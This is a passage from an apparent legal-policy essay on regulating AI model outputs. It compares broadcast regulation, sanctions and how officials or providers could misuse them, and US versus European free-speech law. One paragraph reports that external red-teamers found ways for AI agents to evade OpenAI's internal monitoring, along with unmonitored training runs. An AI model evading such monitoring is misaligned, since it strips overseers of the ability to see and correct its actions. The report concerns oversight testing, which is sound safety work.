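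These numbers are hard to explain away, though they show only who appeared, not who declined an invitation. The test about partisan motives also comes from the legislative history and FCC rulings, since the exemption itself uses only the term "bona fide".

Terry and Ugland argue that the FCC enforced the rule unequally, because its notice covered television talk shows but not talk radio. Conservative hosts dominate talk radio, and one of them, Sean Hannity, had interviewed Ken Paxton, a Republican in the same Senate race, in December. Asked about this, Carr said the FCC had not seen a relevant precedent "being misconstrued on the radio side". His answer is weak because the Stern ruling was about a radio show, and other radio hosts could misread it as easily as television hosts could misread the Leno ruling.

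The FCC has also treated licence challenges differently. In January 2025 its outgoing leadership dismissed complaints about ABC, CBS and NBC stations, along with a challenge to the licence of Fox's Philadelphia station. Under Carr, the FCC revived the three complaints within days but not the Fox challenge, which differed in being largely about what Fox's cable channel had broadcast after the 2020 election. An advocacy group has asked a federal appeals court to make the full commission review the dismissal, and the court ordered the FCC to respond, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Tells FCC To Respond In Fox Philly License Case*. The FCC then asked the court to reject the group's request, according to Law360's *FCC Denies It's Foot-Dragging Review Of Philly TV License*.

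Columbus and his opponents can both be right, because an official can read a statute correctly and still choose to enforce it only against critics. An exemption that depends on motive makes selective enforcement easy, since the official decides whose motives to examine. A drafter can limit this by requiring the regulator to apply each new interpretation to every company of the same size at the same time, and to publish the results.

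### *The View* and ABC's licences

In February the FCC confirmed that it was investigating *The View*. Disney, which owns ABC, petitioned in May for a ruling that the show was exempt. ABC complained that the FCC had compelled it to file the petition (Talkers, *ABC Responds to FCC About its Targeting “The View”*, 2026). The network also pointed to a 2002 ruling in which the FCC had exempted the show (Noveck, *ABC fights back against FCC regulators in dispute over 'The View'*, 2026). More than 77,000 people and groups sent comments, and ABC said most supported the show. In mid-July Hannity's website carried a report titled *FCC Poised to Rule ABC’s “The View” Is Not a News Program*.

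The inquiry affected bookings before any ruling. Tani (2026), in *‘The View’ throttles back political candidate bookings following FCC inquiry*, found that the show had booked fewer candidates since February. A rule meant to let voters hear from more candidates thus had the opposite effect, and the fairness doctrine sometimes reduced coverage of opposing views in the same way.

The FCC had ordered its early reviews of ABC's licences a day after Trump called for ABC to fire Kimmel. The official reason was Disney's diversity practices, and the stations were not due to begin renewal until at least 2028. Disney sued in August, and on November 25 Loren AliKhan, a federal trial judge, blocked the reviews. *Judge blocks FCC review of ABC licenses as commissioner praises ruling* (Commander, 2026) quotes her as writing that "This is not a close case" and that Carr had taken Trump's rhetoric "as his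 marching orders".

The FCC argued that the court could not intervene because the agency had not yet refused to renew any licence. Judge AliKhan disagreed, finding that the early reviews themselves could deter "a broadcaster of ordinary firmness" because it could lose its licences, according to NPR's *U.S. Judge rules FCC violated ABC's free speech rights to please Trump* (2026). She also counted eleven calls by Trump over two years for the FCC to take away ABC's licences. Her order is preliminary and reflects her view that ABC is likely to win. The FCC says the ruling is wrong on the facts and the law.

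The injunction came three weeks after the midterm elections. By then *The View* had gone months without candidates, and Kimmel's own interview with Talarico had run on YouTube instead of ABC. ABC's lawyers blamed government pressure for both decisions. The lawyers had an interest in saying so, but Tani had reported the change at *The View* before Disney sued. A court order issued after an election can protect future interviews, but it comes too late to get earlier ones broadcast before people vote.

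### Pressure on a company that has no licence

AI providers don't hold licences as broadcasters do, but the government can still pressure them. In June 2026 it used export controls to get Claude Fable 5 withdrawn. The Pentagon has also used its position as a buyer of AI against Anthropic.

Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a supplier out of defence work. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation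 Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

That reasoning creates a problem for screening laws. A provider needs some control over its models to filter answers, correct false ones and withdraw a faulty version. A military buyer may have good reason to worry about a supplier that can change a system during an operation. But if the law requires this control and a government buyer can treat it as a danger, the provider may be punished for complying. A screening law should bar government buyers from excluding a supplier solely because it has the safeguards the law requires.

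Officials can also apply pressure through conversations that leave little trace. The Supreme Court considered such pressure in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), a case against Maria Vullo, who had been New York's chief regulator of insurers and banks. The National Rifle Association alleged that after the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, she told executives of the insurance market Lloyd's that she would overlook unrelated violations if they stopped doing business with gun groups. She also issued letters urging insurers and banks to consider the risks to their reputation of dealing with the NRA.

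The Court ruled unanimously that the NRA's suit could continue. Officials may criticise a group and try to persuade companies to drop it, but they may not threaten those companies in order to suppress the group's speech. To distinguish persuasion from threats, courts look at the official's power over the company, the words used, whether the official mentioned bad consequences, and how the company understood the message. The suit could continue even though some of the insurance violations were real. This is especially relevant to AI providers, because a company with thousands of pages of safety paperwork will usually have broken some rule.

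The decision has limits. The Court only assumed that the NRA's allegations were true, and in 2025 an appeals court held that Vullo was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted. A company that fears its regulator may also prefer to give in quietly. A drafter could therefore require officials to put any request about a model's answers in writing, and to publish it within 30 days unless it concerns an active criminal investigation or an unfixed security flaw. Missouri's letters to AI companies about their rankings of presidents were at least in writing, so outsiders could see how weak the evidence was.

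### Who could misuse each sanction

| Sanction | Who could misuse it | What would reveal the misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Licence before release | Officials who delay or refuse a company they dislike | Longer waits than rivals had with similar test results |
| Court order | Officials who exaggerate a danger, or a provider that hides one | Sealed evidence that falls apart on appeal, or test results that surface after release |
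| Fines | A regulator that punishes some companies and ignores others | Very different fines for similar published error rates |
| Private suits | Rich or powerful plaintiffs | Repeated suits against small providers, or large payments to settle weak claims |
| Resident outside evaluators | A provider that controls their access, or evaluators afraid of losing it | A narrower remit or more redactions after a critical report |
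| Published audits | A provider that picks a lenient auditor | Much worse results when a second auditor uses new questions |

### A licence or a court order

A licence is the surest way to keep a dangerous model from the public, which matters most for models that developers cannot recall once people have downloaded them. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would create something close to a licensing requirement. It would bar developers of the most advanced systems from releasing them without taking part in a federal testing programme, and would fine violators at least $1 million a day.

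The danger of a licence is delay. WXUR stayed on the air for the more than six years between its renewal application and the court's decision, but an AI model waiting for its first licence earns nothing. Anthropic replaced its leading public model about every eleven weeks in the second half of 2026, so an official who wanted to hurt a provider could keep asking questions until its model was obsolete, without having to refuse a licence and defend the refusal in court. A licensing law should therefore let a model go on sale when a fixed deadline passes, unless a judge grants the regulator more time.

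Anthropic's leaked draft bill is much more favourable to the company. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. The draft would make it difficult for officials to retaliate against a company, since they would need evidence that persuaded a judge.

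But it would also make a justified block difficult to obtain, because the company usually holds the best evidence and even good access to it may not settle the matter. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, or pursuing goals their developers did not intend. *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) tentatively agreed, but METR was not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. If METR could not be sure, a government lawyer would struggle to prove that a catastrophe was imminent. A better rule would let a judge pause a release for perhaps 30 days on reasonable suspicion, require the company to hand over its test results, and demand much stronger proof for a longer ban.

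The draft's standard is limited to catastrophes, so it would also miss most of what screening laws cover, such as a sexual image of a neighbour or an invented criminal record. The draft would override some state laws, though Anthropic said the wording of the override was "not precise enough" and would be rewritten. If the override applied to laws like Minnesota's ban on nudification tools, it would remove their penalties without replacing them.

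### Fines and private suits

Fines suit ordinary failures better, because a regulator can match them to the harm and a court can reduce them. They should apply both to missed harms and to over-blocking. In the earlier example, a filter missed 500 harmful answers a day and wrongly blocked about 5 million harmless ones. If the law charged $10,000 for each missed harm and nothing for over-blocking, the provider would owe $5 million a day. It could reduce that bill only by catching more harm, most cheaply by making the filter stricter. Charging $1 for each wrongly blocked answer would add about $5 million a day, giving the provider as much reason to fix one error as the other. The regulator would estimate both numbers from samples and charge only for errors above the legal limits.

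A published formula like this also leaves less room for favouritism. The regulator can still choose whom to investigate, so it should test every large provider on the same schedule.

Private suits help people whom the government ignores, because they do not depend on a regulator's willingness to act. They also let plaintiffs choose a weak target, as Trump's campaign appeared to do with WJFW. Even large companies sometimes pay to settle. In December 2024 Disney agreed to pay $16 million, including legal fees, to settle Trump's suit against ABC News, although many outside lawyers thought Disney would have won, NPR reports. Trump was weeks from taking office and appointing the officials who would regulate Disney, though this does not prove that Disney settled out of fear of them. A law could require companies to disclose any settlement with a senior official or candidate, and could make plaintiffs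 who bring frivolous suits pay the legal costs.

### Evaluators inside the company and published audits

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* compares these evaluators to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto their reports. The following month OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other groups. These groups may publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

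Evaluators with this access can find things that no outside test would show. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitored its own AI agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring, and some training runs that were not monitored at all. METR published the gaps in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), and OpenAI now monitors all such training runs of its most capable models, though nobody threatened it with a fine.

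The comparison with banks is too favourable to AI companies, however, because bank examiners work for the government and a bank cannot dismiss them. An AI company that invites evaluators can decline to invite them back. A law could fix this by giving evaluators a term of several years, paying them from a fee on all large providers, and requiring the company to publish how much it redacted. It should also set minimum standards for evaluators. Anthropic's leaked draft would not require them to have a licence, which would keep officials from excluding a critical evaluator but would also let a company hire one that nobody else trusts.

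Published audits are the mildest sanction, since a provider with a bad result loses only customers and reputation. They work poorly when customers do not mind the harm, as when a model readily makes nude images of other people. But they give officials the least control over a model's outputs, and they create a record that can support other sanctions. If a provider knowingly publishes false results, the government can fine it for lying. The government would have to prove what the provider's tests found, much as the FCC proved what WXUR's owners had planned, but it would not have to decide whether the model's politics were acceptable.

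## Testing the duty against free speech law

A provider can ask a court to strike down a screening duty, as xAI did in Minnesota. The First Amendment bars the government from abridging the freedom of speech, but American courts have applied it less strictly to broadcasters than to newspapers or websites. The Supreme Court upheld the fairness doctrine and the limits on daytime indecency because it treated broadcasting as a special case. Anyone copying a broadcast duty into an AI law has to ask whether the reasons for that treatment also apply to AI.

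If a law restricts speech because of what it says, a court usually applies strict scrutiny. The government must show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means of serving it, and most laws fail this test. A law that applies regardless of the message, such as a limit on the volume of loudspeakers, gets intermediate scrutiny, which is easier to pass. Some speech has little or no protection, including defamation, threats, fraud and obscenity. A rule about which answers a model must not give depends on content almost by definition. It therefore faces strict scrutiny unless it covers only unprotected speech, or unless AI answers deserve less protection than other speech.

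### Scarce frequencies and scarce computing power

In *Red Lion v. FCC* (1969), which arose from the radio attack on Fred Cook, the Supreme Court reasoned that two stations on one frequency interfere with each other, so the government has to give the channel to one applicant and turn the others away. The rejected applicants have as much right to speak as the winner, so the winner has no constitutional right to exclusive use of the channel, and the government may require him to share it. The Court called the audience's right to hear a range of views "paramount".

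The economist Ronald Coase had objected a decade before *Red Lion* that nearly everything is scarce, and that the government could sell frequencies as it sells land. Barthold (2026) calls the scarcity argument "poppycock" in *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom. But the Supreme Court has never overruled *Red Lion*.

The Court refused to apply the same idea to newspapers. Under Florida law, a candidate attacked by a newspaper had a right to a free reply in an equally prominent place. Pat Tornillo, a union leader running for the state legislature, demanded space in the *Miami Herald*. His lawyers argued that most cities had only one newspaper left, and the Court described that evidence at length. It still ruled unanimously for the paper in *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974). It reasoned that printing replies would cost money and take up space, that editors might avoid controversy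 to escape the duty, and that deciding what to print was their job. The opinion did not mention *Red Lion*, although the FCC's personal attack rule was very similar to Florida's law.

Advanced chips are expensive and in short supply, but that makes them more like newsprint than like frequencies. One company's training run doesn't interfere with another's, and the government does not give anyone the exclusive right to train a model. A state also can't easily regulate speech through the raw materials used to produce it. As Barthold recounts, Minnesota once taxed the paper and ink that newspapers used in bulk, and the Supreme Court struck the tax down in 1983.

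A licensing law for AI could strengthen the case for content duties. If the government rationed computing power or let only a few companies train large models, rejected applicants would have the grievance that *Red Lion* relied on. However, a court might be reluctant to let the government create a shortage and then use it to justify controlling speech.

The small number of leading models is a weaker argument, because the Court rejected the same argument about newspapers in *Tornillo*. Cable television offers a narrower precedent. In the *Turner Broadcasting* cases of 1994 and 1997, the Court refused to extend *Red Lion* to cable but upheld, by five votes to four, a rule requiring cable systems to carry local stations. The rule did not depend on what the stations said, and a cable operator could cut them off from most of their viewers. A similar rule might survive for a phone's built-in assistant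 if the assistant controlled which news sites the owner could reach. It would be hard to defend for an ordinary chatbot, because users can switch to a rival in seconds.

### Whether a chatbot intrudes

One afternoon in October 1973, the New York radio station WBAI played the comedian George Carlin's monologue about words nobody could say on the air. A man who heard it in his car with his young son complained to the FCC, which put a warning in the station's file. In *FCC v. Pacifica Foundation* (1978), the Supreme Court upheld the FCC 5–4. The majority said that broadcasts enter the home uninvited, that warnings don't protect people who tune in late, and that radio reaches children too young to read. The Court relied heavily on the time of day and did not approve a total ban.

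In 1989 the Supreme Court unanimously struck down a ban on indecent recorded telephone messages. It reasoned that callers have to dial the number, so the message does not surprise an unwilling listener. In *Reno v. ACLU* (1997) it struck down a federal law against showing indecent material to minors online. The Court found that the internet, unlike broadcast spectrum, was not scarce, that people rarely came across such material by accident, and that websites had no reliable way to check a visitor's age. It also found that the law, in trying to protect children, would have kept adults from material they had a right to see.

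A chatbot is closer to the telephone service than to Carlin's broadcast, because the user starts the conversation. But the user does not know what the next answer will contain. Someone who asks for help with chemistry homework has not sought out a sexual reply, and an AI summary at the top of a search page appears whether or not anyone wanted one. *Pacifica* does not support a rule that stops adults from getting what they asked for. It could at most support a narrow duty to keep unrequested sexual material out of answers, and even that would extend the case beyond broadcasting, which the Court has so far refused to do.

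Protecting children is a better reason for regulation. In *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment*, published by the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) cites research finding that 64% of children use chatbots. He argues that age checks have improved so much since 1997 that *Reno*'s objection no longer holds. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court applied only intermediate scrutiny and upheld a Texas law requiring pornography sites to verify ages.

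Thayer reads *Paxton* as letting a state require age checks online for anything it may restrict by age in a shop. Barthold says the decision covers only material that is obscene for minors. He points to *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children. Barthold's reading fits the two decisions better, since the Texas law in *Paxton* was about sexual material and *Brown* still stands. But *Brown* did not involve a product that talked for months with a child who said he wanted to die. A court could treat such conversations differently without deciding that a 15-year-old has no right to ask a chatbot about an election.

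### How far a provider is an editor

AI companies are likely to cite *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) more than any other decision. Florida and Texas had restricted how large social media platforms could remove or demote users' posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered. To guide those courts, a majority also explained that a platform exercises editorial judgement when it applies its own standards to a news feed, and that a government may not override those choices because it thinks the mix of opinions is unbalanced.

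In *The Disintegration of Free Speech*, Mei (2026) argues that this is part of a shift since the 1970s, in which the Court has moved from protecting the free circulation of information to protecting editors' control over it. *Red Lion*, with its emphasis on the audience, fits the older approach. Mei thinks the newer approach endangers democracy but concludes that under it AI-generated content is protected and most rules on content moderation will probably fail. That conclusion carries some weight because Mei wants more regulation.

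In *Moody*, the Court did not decide how to treat algorithms that respond only to users' behaviour. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority, asked in a separate opinion whether a human makes any expressive choice when a platform's owners leave decisions to an AI tool. The judge in *Garcia* relied on Barrett's question when she declined to treat a chatbot's output as speech at that stage of the case.

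Free speech law may treat different parts of the same system differently. A company that writes a policy against racist jokes and trains its model to follow it has made a choice much like a newspaper's editorial choices. But when the model invents a criminal record for someone, nobody at the company chose that output. A law that forces the company to drop its policy therefore interferes with an editorial decision more clearly than a law that makes it correct the false record.

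### Competing views of AI answers

Barthold argues that the First Amendment protects AI answers because providers exercise editorial control when they choose training data and set limits on a model's answers, and because users have a right to receive information from any source. His best precedent on users' rights is *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965). A federal law required Americans to return a postcard before the post office would deliver foreign communist propaganda. The Court struck down the law because it violated the recipient's rights, so the recipient did not have to show that a foreign publisher had any.

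He also warns that without free speech protection for AI answers, a government could order every model to deny that the 2020 election was fair or to refuse to discuss slavery. This is a strong argument for some protection, but it does not show that every AI answer deserves as much as a newspaper editorial.

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, takes a middle position in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024). He argues that no one with constitutional rights is communicating when a model answers. The model has no rights, the user did not write the answer, and the developer built a system that can produce almost any opinion, including ones the developer rejects. He compares the developer to a parent, who is not speaking when her child does. But he accepts that the law protects listeners and the tools people use to speak, and he would apply those weaker protections.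 They would leave room for laws against catastrophic misuse, such as getting a model's help to make a pathogen.

Barthold replies to arguments of this kind that human choice is too vague a test. Jackson Pollock did not know where every drop of paint would land, yet nobody doubts that the law protects his paintings. The comparison works better for a user who generates an image, looks at it and decides to publish it than for a provider. Pollock saw the finished canvas before he sold it, while a provider never sees most of its model's answers.

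In *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not*, Stanger and Schneier (2026) would treat words that no person chose as a product. They would hold the company that built or deployed the system responsible for those words unless a human adopts them as their own. They also accuse companies of changing their account to suit the case. Google spent years telling American courts that its search results were its own opinion, then answered a libel suit in Minnesota by saying that its AI Overview had only summarised the web. Google's positions are inconsistent, but that does not settle the constitutional question, because newspapers have full First Amendment rights and still pay for libel when a plaintiff proves the required fault.

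An older case may be more useful to people who want consumer-safety rules. Two people became critically ill after relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide what was safe to eat, and they sued its publisher. In *Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product under product liability law. It distinguished aviation charts, which pilots use as they would a compass. A pharmacy's chatbot is closer to a chart when it calculates a child's dose from her weight, and closer to a book when it discusses whether drug prices are too high.

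Texas is trying a version of the consumer-safety approach. It has sued OpenAI under consumer protection law, alleging that ChatGPT often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. The First Amendment gives misleading advertising little protection, so a claim that OpenAI misdescribed its product is more likely to survive a free speech challenge than a claim that the advice itself was illegal.

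Megan Iorio of EPIC told a September panel that some of what developers do is expressive and much of it is not (NetCaucus, 2026). Drawing this distinction seems the most workable approach for a drafter, because a court can ask what a particular duty interferes with without having to classify every AI answer at once.

### What courts have decided so far

California passed two laws on election deepfakes in 2024, and Judge John Mendez struck down both in August 2025, for different reasons. The takedown law for platforms such as X conflicted with Section 230, and California agreed not to enforce it against online services, so he did not have to rule on free speech.

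The other law restricted people who distributed deceptive AI-made election content in the 120 days before a vote. The plaintiffs included Christopher Kohls, who had made a video in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice mocked her own campaign. In *Kohls v. Bonta*, Judge Mendez (2025) held that this law violated the First Amendment. He accepted that deepfakes arguably threaten elections but wrote that the problem could not be solved "through censorship or legislative fiat", as The Washington Times (2025) reported. The law allowed parody with a label, but Mendez had found earlier in the case that a label of the required size would have filled the whole screen in Kohls's video.

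A federal judge also restricted enforcement of a labelling law in Montana. A political committee had sent out flyers with photographs of candidates altered to add pride flags and preferred pronouns, and three candidates complained to the state. AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen* records that in September 2026 the judge found that the law restricted speech based on its content and viewpoint. Protecting elections was a compelling interest, but the state had not drafted the law narrowly enough. The order protects only the committee and its treasurer, so Montana can still enforce the law against others. Ambarian (2026), in *Judge restricts enforcement of Montana law against AI 'deepfakes' in campaign ads*, describes the law as a disclosure requirement, so the ruling shows that requiring a label does not guarantee that a law will survive a free speech challenge.

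Both cases involved people who published altered content, not companies whose tools produced it. If a state instead required video tools to refuse to imitate candidates, the rule would stop Kohls's parody before he made it, and a court would probably treat the ban on the tool as a ban on the speech. A provider may choose not to make such videos, as OpenAI chose to suspend Dean.Bot's developer, but a state has much less freedom to require that choice.

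Companies have had less success in cases about what a platform promotes. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (Judge Nelson, 2025), decided in September 2025, a federal appeals court refused to block most of a California law on children's personalised social media feeds. Barthold lists that decision among rulings that treat Justice Barrett's questions as if they were answers. In August 2026 a federal court in San Jose also denied motions by several large technology companies. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) objects that the court protected a company's decision to block speech but not its decision to recommend it. If other courts adopt that distinction, a provider's filters would have more protection than its model's suggestions.

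The Minnesota nudification ruling left the free speech question open, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. In a suit over the Florida State University shooting, a victim's widow argues that the First Amendment does not shield OpenAI, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Neither case has settled whether a chatbot's answers are protected speech, so any ranking of duties is a forecast.

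### Which duties are likely to survive

| Duty on the provider | Chance of surviving in the US | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Screen for content that is already unlawful | Good | Whether the law requires fault and keeps to recognised categories |
| Refuse specified dangerous help | Fairly good | How precisely the law describes the help, and whether refusal prevents harm |
| Limit what minors can get | Good for sexual material, uncertain for the rest | Whether courts read *Paxton* broadly |
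| Prevent "harmful" answers in general | Poor | Vagueness, and the lawful speech it would discourage |
| Answer certain requests, or not block certain content | Poor, better for translation and similar services | Whether the provider is using its own editorial judgement |
| Give balanced or neutral answers | Very poor, except in government contracts | *Tornillo* and *Moody* |

**Unlawful content.** The categories of unprotected speech are narrower than their names suggest. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that the government cannot ban computer-made sexual images of children who do not exist unless the images are obscene. A drafter should therefore cover obscene images and images of identifiable real children in separate clauses.

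Sexual images of adults are a harder case, and Mei finds no existing exception that fits them comfortably. But in 2020 the Minnesota Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny to a ban on sharing private sexual images without consent and upheld it. That law required prosecutors to show that the person sharing the image knew or should have known that the person shown had not consented. The state's nudification law requires neither fault nor lack of consent, and Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) argues that it is not narrowly tailored. Adding both requirements would answer much of that criticism and still cover the images that the three women described to legislators.

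Liability without fault is a problem for text as well. The Supreme Court held in 1974 that states may not impose it for defamation, and had already protected a bookseller from it in *Smith v. California*. An AI provider could not rely fully on *Smith*, because its own system produces the answer. Penalising a provider for exceeding a published error limit, or for ignoring a complaint, would still be legally safer than penalising it for a single bad answer.

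In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court allowed a suit against the publisher of *Hit Man*, a manual that a contract killer had followed. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended criminals to use the book. An AI provider will not make a similar concession, so a state could not simply copy the theory. The Supreme Court went further in 2010 and upheld a ban on giving expert training to foreign terrorist groups, even for peaceful purposes.

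The law should require providers to screen for specific help, such as steps for producing a nerve agent, rather than for toxicology in general. The state will also need evidence that refusing such requests prevents harm. If users can get the same steps from a library or a downloadable model, the provider will argue that the law burdens speech without preventing harm.

Even Barthold accepts the part of a Michigan bill that would keep chatbots from having sexually explicit conversations with minors. He says he is also open to a ban on persuading a minor to commit suicide, but he objects to the bill's provision on prioritizing "validation" of a user's beliefs. A legislature should therefore list the few things a chatbot may not do with a child rather than ban companion chatbots outright.

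Age checks also affect adults, who may have to identify themselves. Thayer is too optimistic in thinking that this matters less with a chatbot because nobody else is there to judge the user. Chat logs can reach other people, as they did in the San Francisco case about the alleged stalker.

**General harm standards.** The federal appeals court for the western states kept in place a block on a California requirement that online companies reduce children's risk of exposure to harmful material, Legal Newsline reports. Barthold makes the same objection to a "duty of care" for AI, arguing that when the product is speech, the duty becomes a duty to censor. That objection goes too far if it covers every feature of a chatbot. A state could require parental controls or a way to reach a human in an emergency without deciding which opinions are dangerous.

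A New York bill shows how a broad rule can restrict far too much speech. It would bar chatbots from giving any "substantive response, information, or advice" that amounts to practising a licensed profession. Read literally, it could stop a pharmacy's chatbot from explaining what a drug label means. The state could instead forbid chatbots to claim they have a medical licence, a narrow rule against deception.

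To uphold a duty to present opposing views, a court would have to accept for AI what *Tornillo* rejected for a newspaper. A government can ask for neutrality in models it buys, and Barthold, who dislikes the federal order on "woke" AI, thinks the order may be constitutional for that reason. Requiring providers to publish their results on matched political questions is less risky than requiring balance, but a court could still strike it down. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. A disclosure rule should cover only methods and counts, and not make a provider describe its own answers as biased.

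Under *Moody*, the sample clause's limit on over-blocking may also be unconstitutional, because it would force a provider to give answers it prefers to refuse. Section 315 imposes a similar duty on stations, but stations, unlike AI providers, hold licences. A legislature could make the limit voluntary and offer some protection from lawsuits to providers that meet it. It could also hold a provider to its own published promises about what the model will answer. The rule for translating a candidate's speech has a better chance of surviving a challenge than a general limit, because a translator conveys someone else's message rather than its own.

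The drafter should also plan ahead in case a court strikes down the over-blocking limit but keeps the penalties for missed harm. The statute could reduce those penalties to a fixed level if the limit is struck down. This is the opposite of the advice for takedown duties under Section 230, where separate clauses let the useful part survive alone.

### How European human rights law differs

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects expression but attaches "duties and responsibilities" to it. A government may restrict speech if the law is clear enough for people to foresee its effects, serves an aim listed in the article and is necessary in a democratic society. Courts weigh the harm the restriction targets against the burden it imposes, and do not begin with a strong presumption against rules based on content. They must also consider the right to private life in Article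 8, which can require a state to protect people from abuse by others.

The European Court of Human Rights has accepted duties that an American court would probably reject. In *Delfi v. Estonia* (2015), it let Estonia hold a news website liable for readers' threats and hate speech, even though the site removed the comments the day it received a complaint. In *NIT v. Moldova* (2022), it upheld the withdrawal of a television channel's licence for repeatedly failing to give balanced political coverage. The court reviewed the national safeguards and the channel's earlier penalties in that case, so the ruling does not let governments revoke licences at will.

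Bans on sexual deepfakes, and fault-based liability for ignoring complaints, would therefore be easier to defend in Europe. A balance duty could plausibly survive, though *NIT* was about a licensed broadcaster and a court might treat a chatbot differently. A ban on "harmful" answers could still fail because nobody could tell what it covered. An over-blocking limit would probably be more likely to survive than in the United States, since a European court could weigh users' right to receive information against the provider's wish to refuse.
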